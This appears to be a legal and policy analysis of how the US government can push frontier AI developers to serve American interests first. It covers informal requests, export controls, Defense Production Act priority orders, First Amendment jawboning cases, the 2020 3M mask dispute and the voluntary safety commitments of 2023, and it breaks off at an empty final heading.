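# Would Frontier AI Developers Put US Interests First? Government Requests, Orders and Company Responses

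## How the government can steer an AI company: requests, contracts and orders

A few American-owned companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Writers on AI policy call them frontier developers. They sell to customers worldwide, and the US government sometimes has views on which of them should be served first. In a domestic-first request, the government asks a company to serve American agencies, firms or users before foreign ones, or to exclude foreign ones. Such a request raises the questions of whether the company must comply and whether it will.

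In September 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, until US agencies had tested them. A senior official gave Politico the reason: "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Stan mentions no legal order behind the request. The British institute had no legal right to the models either, since developers had only ever given it access voluntarily. Anthropic appears to have complied. It kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute and offered it only to a set of US organisations, while telling the public that it was working with the government to widen access.

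As far as outsiders can tell, the company complied even though it did not have to. The legal question still matters because the officials who make requests often have colleagues who can issue orders, and a company weighing a request will consider what could follow a refusal.

### Four things the government may want

Domestic-first requests differ in what they take from the company, and a developer may grant one readily and fight another.

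Securing earlier or guaranteed access for US agencies and firms usually takes the least government pressure. This is the aim of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities exceed a threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency. A developer that joins can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other outsiders get it. The developer can then work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organisations that may use the model early. Foreign customers still get the model, but later.

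A company loses customers when it denies foreigners access to its models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to shut all foreign nationals out of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under US export law, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreigner on American soil makes a "deemed export" to the foreigner's home country. According to Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it cut everyone off for a while.

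A delayed release keeps a model from the general public, including Americans, while agencies test it or defenders patch the software flaws it can find. Delay favours the United States only if American agencies and selected American firms use the model in the meantime. By July 2026, delaying releases and choosing who got early access had begun to merge. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

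The government may also want freedom to use a model as it likes. Meeting this demand takes nothing from foreign customers, but it requires the company to relax its own policy. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts include the phrase "any lawful use" within 180 days. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes the resulting conflict with Anthropic, whose existing contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon had originally agreed to those terms.

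Anthropic's record shows how much these wishes can differ. In February the company refused to drop its limits on military use despite a direct threat, but in September it kept Mythos 5.1 from British testers. Anyone predicting whether a developer will "put US interests first" has to specify which of the four things the government is asking for.

### The instruments, from weakest to strongest

The government has about eight ways to steer an AI company. Requests, pledges and testing agreements are voluntary, in that no law compels a company to enter them or stay in them. Export licence requirements, orders under the Defense Production Act (DPA, a 1950 law that lets the government direct industry for national defence) and statutes are formal requirements with legal penalties for breach. Procurement falls in between, because a company can choose whether to sell to the government but is bound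 by any contract it signs.

| Instrument | Who can use it | How fast | What refusal costs | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Any official | Same day | Nothing in law; perhaps goodwill, or a stronger instrument next | The official who made it |
| Public pledge | The White House or an agency invites it; the company makes it | Days to weeks | Bad publicity | The company |
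| Testing agreement | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing body) or another agency, with the company's consent | Weeks to months | Public pressure; a poorer relationship with the testers | Normally either side |
| Procurement contract | Any agency with money to spend | Weeks to months | The contract | Either side within its terms; the government can usually end a contract for its own convenience |
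| Exclusion from procurement | The Pentagon, through a supply-chain risk designation; the president, for all agencies | Days to weeks | Federal sales, and contractors' use of the product in Pentagon work | The officials who imposed it, a later administration or a court |
| Export licence requirement | The Commerce Department | At once, if it sends the company an "is-informed letter" | Civil or criminal penalties for exporting without a licence | The Commerce Department or Congress; courts within narrow limits |
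| DPA order | The president, or agencies to which the president has delegated the power | Days | Criminal penalties | The president, a court, or Congress by letting the act lapse |
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Months to years | Whatever penalty Congress sets | Congress, or a court that finds it unconstitutional |

The table ranks instruments by legal force, which doesn't always match how much they harm a company. Exclusion from procurement places no legal duty on the company. Yet Grossi (2026), in *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight*, considers it punishment that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and the president told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Rostoum points out that officials had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries and had never before applied it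 to an American company.

Congress has the most authority but moves slowest, while the Commerce Department can act within hours. In Anthropic's account of the June export order, the government gave it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details of the alleged vulnerability. The White House called the order a last resort. The two accounts conflict, but the restrictions took effect without a transition period, and the administration lifted them after several weeks without needing a vote. Such restrictions are useful for bargaining because officials can impose and lift them so easily.

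Officials also combine instruments. In a single week of February 2026, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted military use of Anthropic's technology and named three possible consequences of refusal. Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) lists these as loss of the contract, designation as a supply-chain risk and an order under the DPA. Rozenshtein notes that the last two conflict, since one treats the company as a danger to the military and the other treats its product as indispensable. But they did not have to be consistent to serve as threats. "Sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage", says James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, whom Rozenshtein quotes.

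The government puts some pressure on companies even when an arrangement is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that earlier federal testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not cover every frontier developer, and that the new voluntary framework could have gaps if major developers stay out. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House had already publicly called on one of them, Meta, in June to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others were doing. Such an appeal has no legal force, but it makes a company's refusal public.

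### Which instrument reaches which wish

The strongest instruments suit some of the four wishes better than others, and the DPA suits early access best. It lets the president put a government order ahead of a company's other orders, a power that Rozenshtein regards as well established and regularly used for defence procurement, including software. The president can also require companies to accept contracts, and can allocate goods and services subject to conditions. These broader powers are largely untested, and the government would probably need them to remove a developer's usage restrictions from a model. The statute does not make clear whether Claude, Anthropic's model, would be the same product on new terms without those restrictions, or a product that Anthropic doesn't make. Rozenshtein thinks the statute's broad allocation clause somewhat favours the first reading, which would help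 the government, but that an order to retrain the model would have a weaker legal basis.

Congress also has to keep renewing most of the DPA, and Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says the authority lapsed altogether in October and November 2025. The current extension came in a stopgap spending bill, which became law in early September after votes of 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The extension clause, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moves the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The priority and allocation powers are among those that expire then unless Congress acts again.

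Congress may renew the Defense Production Act for longer but limit when the president can use it. In April a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the act to 2031 and confine its priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). At present the president need only deem an order necessary or appropriate for national defence. Controlling a material's distribution in the civilian market also requires a finding that the material is scarce and critical. The proposed limit may restrict the president less than it appears to, because the president also declares national emergencies.

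Export controls are suited to keeping a model from foreigners, but to little else. The government has no obvious tool for delaying a model's release. In Executive Order 14409, the president expressly disclaimed any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models, and in July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed compulsory evaluation before release among the proposals in Congress. An official who wants an American company to withhold a model from American customers therefore has a strong reason to ask the company to do so voluntarily, or to use a power that Congress created for another purpose.

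### Why an executive order does not bind a company by itself

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. Such orders generally govern officials and agencies and usually affect private individuals only indirectly, according to a 1957 House committee report quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2014). The president has no power over citizens and their rights except where the Constitution or a statute grants it. Under the modern rule, a directive has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a delegation from Congress (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*).

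The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills and keep them running through a strike. The Supreme Court held that the president lacked the power to do so. Courts still use the scheme from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, in which presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and lowest when the president acts against the will of Congress.

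An executive order can impose duties on AI companies when it draws on a statute. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the information-gathering part of the DPA to require AI companies to report on their training runs and safety tests, and a company that ignored the rule risked breaking the law. President Trump's Order 14409 names no particular statute. It assigns every task to an agency or an official and says only that developers "would be able to" take part, so a company can ignore the framework without breaking any law. Trump ended the Biden reporting rule by revoking the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Any duty that depends on an executive order can be ended by a later president in the same way.

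The indirect effects can still be large, because the agencies the president instructs also buy software and issue export licences. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the June order voluntary in form but warns of mandatory implications. By October, Conner was calling the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026), though the administration had not published the framework. Rostoum goes further and argues that the export order against Anthropic turned voluntary review into required oversight.

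That last argument is slightly weaker than it seems. By Rostoum's own account, the US and UK governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, so the export order did not punish a company for not taking part. Developers could conclude from the order either that refusing a government with such powers is dangerous or that cooperating will not protect them.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agencies, courts can review what an agency does to carry out a presidential order, but not the president's own actions. If the agency only invites companies to cooperate voluntarily, a court has little to strike down.

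### When a request becomes unlawful pressure

American lawyers call informal government pressure on private parties "jawboning". Much of it is lawful. Officials may criticise companies, argue with them and ask them for things, and Lakier (2026) notes in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* that courts and lawyers have long seen this as a normal part of an official's job. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, forbids officials from using threats to coerce a private party into suppressing or punishing speech. But as a witness before the Senate Commerce Committee observed, it may be hard to know whether a request carries an implicit "or else".

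The Supreme Court limited informal government pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles that it considered unfit for young people. It had no power to ban a book or punish anyone, but its notices mentioned that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited a distributor to check what it had done. The Court found the scheme unconstitutional. Reason's *The Supreme Court Ruled Against 'Informal Censorship' 6 Decades Ago* (2026) summarises the holding as saying that pressure from an agency with no enforcement power can violate the First Amendment if it is apt to discourage protected speech. This could help an AI company. The office that made the September request about British testers does not issue export licences, but under *Bantam Books* that fact alone would not make its request constitutional.

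*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) applied the principle to an official with regulatory power. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop the association because it advocated gun rights. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with the association. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that "a government official cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly", as quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. To identify coercion, the Court considered the wording and tone of the message, the official's authority over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether it mentioned bad consequences. Because the case was an appeal from a dismissal, the justices assumed that the allegations were true. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the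 NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) stresses that the association still had to prove them.

A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court made such claims harder to bring. Two states and several social media users said that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Court held that the plaintiffs had no standing to ask for an injunction, so it did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024), the plaintiffs needed to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's speech, and they could not. According to the syllabus of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), officials had played a part in some of the platforms' moderation decisions, but the platforms also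 had their own reasons to moderate posts and often used their own judgment.

These cases help an AI company that wants to refuse a domestic-first request less than the quotations suggest, for two reasons. First, they protect speech, and no court has settled how far building or releasing a model counts as speech. FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that the First Amendment covers both the safeguards in Claude and the company's statements about them. Rozenshtein calls the question of training decisions unsettled. Second, Sotomayor's rule only helps where the government could not lawfully order the same thing directly. If the Commerce Department may lawfully require a licence before foreigners use a model, an official who asks the company to keep foreigners out is asking for something the government could have ordered. The coercion cases look more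 useful against a demand that a company drop its safeguards or its public position on them than against a demand about who gets the model first.

The businesses that received the pressure did not sue in any of the three cases. Publishers sued over the notices to distributors, the NRA over the messages to insurers, and states and users over the messages to platforms. A company that gives in has usually decided that a quarrel with the government would be worse than complying, and a lawsuit would start that quarrel. *Jawboning Little Tech*, from the venture capital firm a16z, argues that because of the difference in power, a company may hear any request as a demand backed by the threat of retaliation. The firm has an interest in weaker government pressure on the companies it invests in, but its account is consistent with the court record.

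Outsiders who lose access to a model are poorly placed to sue in the company's place. They would have to show that they lost access because of the government's request rather than the company's own caution, which is difficult because a developer worried about cyberattacks nearly always has its own reasons to limit a release. Foreign customers face a further obstacle, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

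Anthropic did sue in March 2026 (Brown, 2026, *A First Amendment Right Not To Use AI for Evil?*). But it had refused the Pentagon in public, and by the company's account the government had already retaliated, so it had little left to gain from silence. Calvert (2026), in *The JAWBONE Act*, explains that the basic problem with an official's private pressure is that, unlike a statute restricting speech, it is not visible or open to prompt challenge in court. The bill of that name, which has sponsors from both parties, attempts to address officials' threats. Reason's *Bipartisan JAWBONE Act Targets Government Censorship Threats* (2026) notes that the sponsors have credible complaints about officials of both major parties.

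## Masks in 2020: a request to serve Americans first, and the law behind it

A company can resist a domestic-first request without going to court. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the American manufacturer 3M publicly objected to a White House request that it stop exporting masks to Canada and Latin America. Three days later the White House accepted a deal that let the exports continue. The government wanted 3M to supply Americans faster and foreigners less, and it has since wanted the same from AI developers.

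### What the White House asked 3M to do

3M makes N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter fine particles from the air. In a statement on 3 April, 3M (2020) said the administration had asked it to import more respirators from its plants abroad. The company had agreed, and that week it had secured China's approval to ship 10 million from a Chinese factory. The administration had also asked it to stop sending American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America.

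By then President Trump had invoked the DPA. In the White House's *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding 3M Company*, signed on 2 April, he directed the secretary of homeland security to use every power in the act to acquire N95s from 3M and its affiliates. The head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, would decide how many. The order did not mention exports. IndustryWeek's *3M Resists White House Request to Stop Mask Exports* points out that the president never explicitly ordered the company to stop exporting. Global Trade Alert's *Request that 3M not export respirators manufactured in the United States* classes the demand as a request without legal force.

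That distinction gave 3M only limited protection. The company's American plants made about 35 million N95s a month, and FEMA could have tried to use priority orders to claim all of them, leaving none to export.

The president also applied pressure in public. FOX 9's *3M responds to President Trump, says there are 'significant humanitarian implications'* reports that he tweeted that evening that "We hit 3M hard today" and that there would be "a big price to pay". He also presented export decisions as his to make. He said he could have used the act to cut off medical orders bound for Italy but had told officials to let them go through, according to the American Presidency Project's *Remarks at a White House Coronavirus Task Force Press Briefing* (2020).

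In its reply the next day, 3M accepted the priority order and the request for imports, and objected only to ending exports. It said that stopping them would have "significant humanitarian implications", because health workers in Canada and Latin America depended on it as a critical supplier. It also said that other countries would probably retaliate by holding back their own respirators, as some had already done, which could leave the United States with fewer. The second argument probably mattered more to Washington, because it was about American supply. It was also credible, since 3M needed Chinese consent for the imports the administration wanted.

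The president said at that day's briefing, "We're not at all happy with 3M" (Meyer and Murray, 2020, *President Trump goes to war with 3M*, Fortune). He also signed a second order, *Allocating Certain Scarce or Threatened Health and Medical Resources to Domestic Use*, which, unlike the first, concerned exports. It directed FEMA to keep N95s, other respirators, surgical masks and medical gloves in the country, using what the law firm Baker McKenzie called an "obscure authority" in the DPA.

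The second order gave officials the legal power to stop 3M's exports, but officials aimed it at brokers and distributors who were buying up American supplies to sell abroad. In the White House's *Statement on the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020), issued the same day, the president said manufacturers could still export when that was consistent with US policy and in the national interest. FEMA's rule followed on 8 April and was to last 120 days. According to a summary by AdvaMed (2020), the trade association for medical device makers, customs officers would detain shipments while FEMA decided whether to keep them, but certain US manufacturers were exempt.

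### The deal, and who paid for it

3M and the administration reached an agreement on 6 April. 3M (2020) announced that it would import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from its factory in China, and keep supplying Canada and Latin America from its American plants. The administration promised to help remove export and regulatory obstacles. The president credited "my actions, under the DPA" for what he called "a very amicable agreement", according to the American Presidency Project. In Canada, *3M makes deal with White House* (McCarten, 2020) reported that 3M had come to the country's rescue.

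3M's own figures suggest that the deal reduced supply to some countries that had no part in the dispute. The company said it made 1.1 billion respirators a year worldwide, or about 92 million a month. About 35 million of those were made in the United States, which leaves about 57 million a month from plants elsewhere. Under the deal, 3M promised to import 55.5 million a month for Americans. If the figures count the same products, 3M had committed nearly everything it made abroad, at least until new capacity began to come online two or three months later. Canada and Latin America kept their supply, but the Chinese plant's other customers were likely to get less.

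It is unclear how much the DPA contributed. 3M had agreed to increase imports before the president signed anything, though perhaps not by 166.5 million masks. The administration had only requested that 3M stop exporting, and the company kept doing so. 3M could offer the government a large foreign supply in place of the exports, and an AI developer may have no equivalent. But exporting masks leaves fewer for Americans, whereas foreign use of an AI model does not use up the model. The scarce resource in AI is the computing capacity that runs the model.

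### How a priority order works

The DPA's priority and allocation powers come from section 101. Under the act, national defence includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* lists missile production and baby formula deliveries among the ways administrations have used the act.

Presidents delegate these powers to departments. For most industrial goods the Commerce Department's regulations apply, and under them a priority order, known as a "rated order", goes through four steps:

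1. An agency marks its order with a rating and a delivery date. A "DX" rating, reserved for the most urgent programmes, outranks the ordinary "DO" rating, and both outrank every unrated order.
2. The company has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It must normally accept if it supplies the product. Having promised its capacity to unrated customers is no excuse, and if it cannot meet the date it must offer the earliest one it can. It may refuse to supply something that it doesn't sell, or a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale or payment.
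3. The company reschedules its other work as far as it needs to. Between two orders of equal rank, the one due first takes precedence. The company may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order.
4. The company passes the rating on to its own suppliers, whose other customers may then have to wait as well.

Anyone who wilfully disobeys faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000 under the act, or both. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but its executives would take the threat of prison or a court order seriously.

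Displaced customers have little recourse. Section 707 of the act bars damages for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Complying with informal requests may also protect a supplier from liability. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of airliners late to Eastern Air Lines while giving military work precedence, often at officials' informal request. Eastern won a judgment of about $25 million, but a federal appeals court overturned it in 1976, reasoning that informal priorities could excuse the delays. The sales contracts excused delays caused by government priorities, so the case may offer less protection to a developer whose contracts lack such a clause.

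Allocation orders can go further by requiring a company to reserve capacity for future rated orders, take or stop some action, or limit how much of a product goes to a given use. To control general distribution in the civilian market, however, the president must find that the product is scarce and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. Mondaq (2020) notes that the president made the section 101 determination for medical supplies in the orders of 2 April.

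### An example with computing capacity

A hypothetical company rents out servers and also trains its own AI models. American customers use 5,000 of its 10,000 servers, foreign customers use 3,000, and the company trains its next model on the other 2,000. The Pentagon sends a DO order for 4,000 servers for six months. The company accepts, pauses its training, and takes the other 2,000 servers it needs from its customers in proportion to their use. Later, a DX order for 7,000 servers arrives.

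| Servers used by | At the start | After the DO order | After the DX order |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX order | 0 | 0 | 7,000 |
| DO order | 0 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| American customers | 5,000 | 3,750 | 0 |
| Foreign customers | 3,000 | 2,250 | 0 |
| The company's own training | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The DX order leaves only 3,000 servers for the earlier DO order and none for anyone else. The company must tell the agency behind the DO order about the shortfall.

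After the first order, the company could have taken all 2,000 servers from foreign customers, leaving them with 1,000, without taking any from American ones. A rating puts the government's order first but does not rank the remaining customers by nationality. If officials want American firms to come before foreign ones, they have to authorise those firms to place their own rated orders, use the allocation power, or ask the company.

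Section 707 would protect the company against claims over the 2,000 servers that it had to take from customers. If it cut off all 3,000 servers used by foreign customers and cited the order as the reason, it would have a much weaker defence for the extra 1,000, because the order did not require it to take them. A foreign customer might also sue abroad, where a judge need not apply an American statute as an American court would.

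### Can the act reach AI?

The government's case is strongest for computing capacity. Section 101 covers services and facilities as well as goods, and cloud companies already sell computing to the public, so a rated order would be for something they already supply. A developer that sells access to a model but does not rent out servers could object that raw computing is not its product. The government might then order model access, which the developer sells, or try to allocate the servers as facilities.

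Access to a released model raises few new problems, but an unreleased model is a harder case. The regulations let a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply, and a developer could say it does not yet supply a model still in testing. The government could reasonably point out that the statute applies to anyone the president finds "capable" of performing the contract, and does not require that the product already be on sale. The exception for unsupplied items comes from the Commerce Department's regulations, which the department could rewrite.

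The dispute over contract terms escalated in February 2026, when the Pentagon raised the possibility of using the DPA to remove Anthropic's restrictions on military use. A company in that position can argue that a usage policy it applies to every customer is one of its regular terms of sale, which a buyer under a rated order must accept. The rule against treating rated orders worse than others would not help the government, since every customer gets the same restrictions. The government can reply that "terms of sale or payment" means matters such as price and credit, not what the military does with a product after buying it. The company seems to have the better argument if the government relies only on the priority power, but the broader allocation power makes the outcome much less certain.

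An order to retrain a model would require the broadest reading of the act. Supporters of such a reading can cite March 2020, when the president used the DPA to have General Motors build ventilators, which it had not previously made. But General Motors had already started on the project with a ventilator company, so the order did not settle whether the government could force an unwilling manufacturer into a new line of business. Retraining also needs skilled staff, and section 101 excludes employment contracts from the priority power. The government could order a company to deliver a retrained model, but it could not use that power to make particular engineers stay and build one. The company could also raise the unsettled First Amendment argument about training.

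A developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. Congress did not have AI in mind when it passed the DPA in 1950. The argument is weak against an ordinary purchase of computing time, because the act is meant to let the government buy things first, but it is stronger against an attempt to decide what values or refusals every copy of a model should have.

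The act is poorly suited to keeping a model from foreigners. The orders of April 2020 show that officials can use the allocation power to keep goods in the country, but those orders were based on a real shortage of masks. Officials would have to argue that a model is scarce, even though serving one more foreign user takes only some computing time. They could more plausibly argue that computing power is scarce and reserve it for Americans.

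### What the steel seizure case adds

When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the DPA still included a power to requisition property, but he did not use it. The government told the Supreme Court that the procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis, and relied instead on the president's own constitutional powers. The Court struck down the seizure 6–3 in *Youngstown*, less than two months after it began.

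The following year Congress let the president's power to requisition property under the act expire, along with the act's powers over wages, prices and labour disputes, as Taxpayers for Common Sense recounts. This history helps a developer if the government tries to take possession of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. The government could reply that it was allocating a product temporarily, not taking ownership, but that reply would be less convincing the more an order resembled a permanent handover.

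*Youngstown* would be much less useful to a company challenging an ordinary rated order. Section 101 plainly authorises priority contracts, which puts the president in the strongest position under Justice Jackson's scheme. Most disputes over AI would therefore be about how to read the statute. If a court found that the DPA did not cover retraining, the president would have to defend the order on constitutional authority alone, as Truman tried to do during the Korean War.

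### The act's status in late 2026

As of 5 December 2026, the priority and allocation powers are still in force, but the stopgap extension expires on 11 December. The administration has kept using the act since the previous deadline of 30 September. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describes plans, announced on 8 October, to spend up to $150 million on oil refineries. The money comes from a different part of the act, which also expires on 11 December.

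During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. The law firm Haynes Boone thinks they can arguably still place rated orders under umbrella contracts that already carry a rating, so an AI company with such a contract might keep receiving priority orders. The government can also turn to older statutes. President George H. W. Bush used them to secure priority for military supplies when the act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War. Those statutes would be less useful in a civilian emergency.

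Section 707 is one of the provisions that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company that displaced customers to fill a rated order would still be protected from those customers' claims after the priority power lapsed.

Congress may also narrow the allocation power when it next renews the act. A House bill to extend the act to 2031 (House of Representatives, 2026) would limit control over a material's general distribution in the civilian market to one year. The president could add up to 180 days after reporting to Congress that national defence required it. If the bill passed in that form, an allocation order reserving scarce computing for Americans could last about 18 months at most.

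## Safety commitments under Biden and Trump: what survived a change of president

The Defense Production Act also lets the president demand information from industry. In October 2023, President Biden used that power to make AI developers report on their largest training runs. Seven companies had already made voluntary safety promises at the White House in July 2023, and in 2024 two of them agreed to let the government test their new models before release. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the reporting duty but left the promises and testing agreements in place.

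### Promises without penalties

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made their safety commitments on 21 July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The text, which OpenAI republished, contains eight commitments. The companies promised to "red-team" their models, which means having testers attack a model to find its flaws. The testers would check whether a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or copy itself, among other dangers. The companies would share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, and reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. They would mark AI-generated audio and images so that people could recognise them, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The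 remaining two commitments were to research AI's risks to society and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of the commitments put Americans first. The companies promised to engage with "governments, including the U.S. government", and the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists 20 other countries that the administration consulted about the commitments.

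The wording also left the companies a lot of room. In July, the promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company behind the frontier might never have built one that qualified. The September version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. But it also added qualifiers, so a company had to test for a given danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

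The White House set no penalties for breaking the commitments and assigned no one to check compliance. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, can pursue companies for deceptive statements, but it would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to "work toward" sharing information.

The companies said they intended the promises to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", so a change of president would not end them.

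### What the 2023 order made companies report

Biden's order of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports. The duty fell on any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the duty applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A company had to report:

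- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected them;
- the results of its red-team tests, and what it had done to make the model safer.

Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster of exactly that size would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the threshold for models at its theoretical maximum speed, and real training runs are slower. Before a company started training, officials could therefore learn from the cluster reports that it was able to cross the model threshold.

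Companies had to report their test results, but this part of the order did not require them to pass any test or wait for permission to release a model.

The order treated foreigners differently in one provision, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their servers to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. That provision relied on a separate law on economic emergencies.

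The department sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would report any planned training run or cluster for the next six months that exceeded the thresholds, and they would have 30 days to answer the department's questions. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. Because "all or virtually all models in use" fell below the model threshold, the rule would mainly cover future models.

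The DPA exists to supply national defence, so the department had to explain how the reports served that purpose. It argued in part that the government must be ready to make sure American defence firms can get the models that American developers build, and so needed to know who was building them. The legal case for the reporting rule therefore rested partly on securing supply for American industry, although the rule is usually remembered as a safety measure. The rule demanded only information, but officials who later wanted to send a developer a rated order would have known whom to send it to.

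### How far companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the July 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to model weights to staff who need it. They looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published themselves by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored each company separately on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

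The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13.3%. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business better. If so, some of the high scores reflect things the companies would have done anyway.

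Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives two averages, 17% and 22.9%, because its text counts Palantir among eleven companies that scored zero, while its detailed score table gives Palantir full marks. Either way, the next lowest average was higher, at 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest, 92.2%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but companies that don't make audio or image models passed automatically. The eight that do averaged 83.9%.

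Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their 2024 testing agreements, which gave officials direct access to their models. Companies got no credit for selling to agencies, testifying before Congress or joining a large government-run consortium on AI safety, to which all 16 belonged. Outsiders could see little sharing under the general promise until the government negotiated specific terms with individual companies.

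A company could keep its commitments and still score low, because only the commitment on public reporting included a promise to publish what it was doing. Companies also have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their model weights. Scores may also be too high. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had no record of what each company did before it signed, so they could not measure how much the commitments changed company behaviour.

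The study's evidence also stops three weeks before Trump took office, so it cannot show whether companies did less to keep their promises once Biden, who had asked for them, was gone. Wang and colleagues note only that nobody undid the promises. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported progress on promises the company had made at international summits in Britain and South Korea. This suggests that at least one developer still thought voluntary promises worth reporting on, though these were not the ones it had made to the White House.

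### What Trump ended and what he kept

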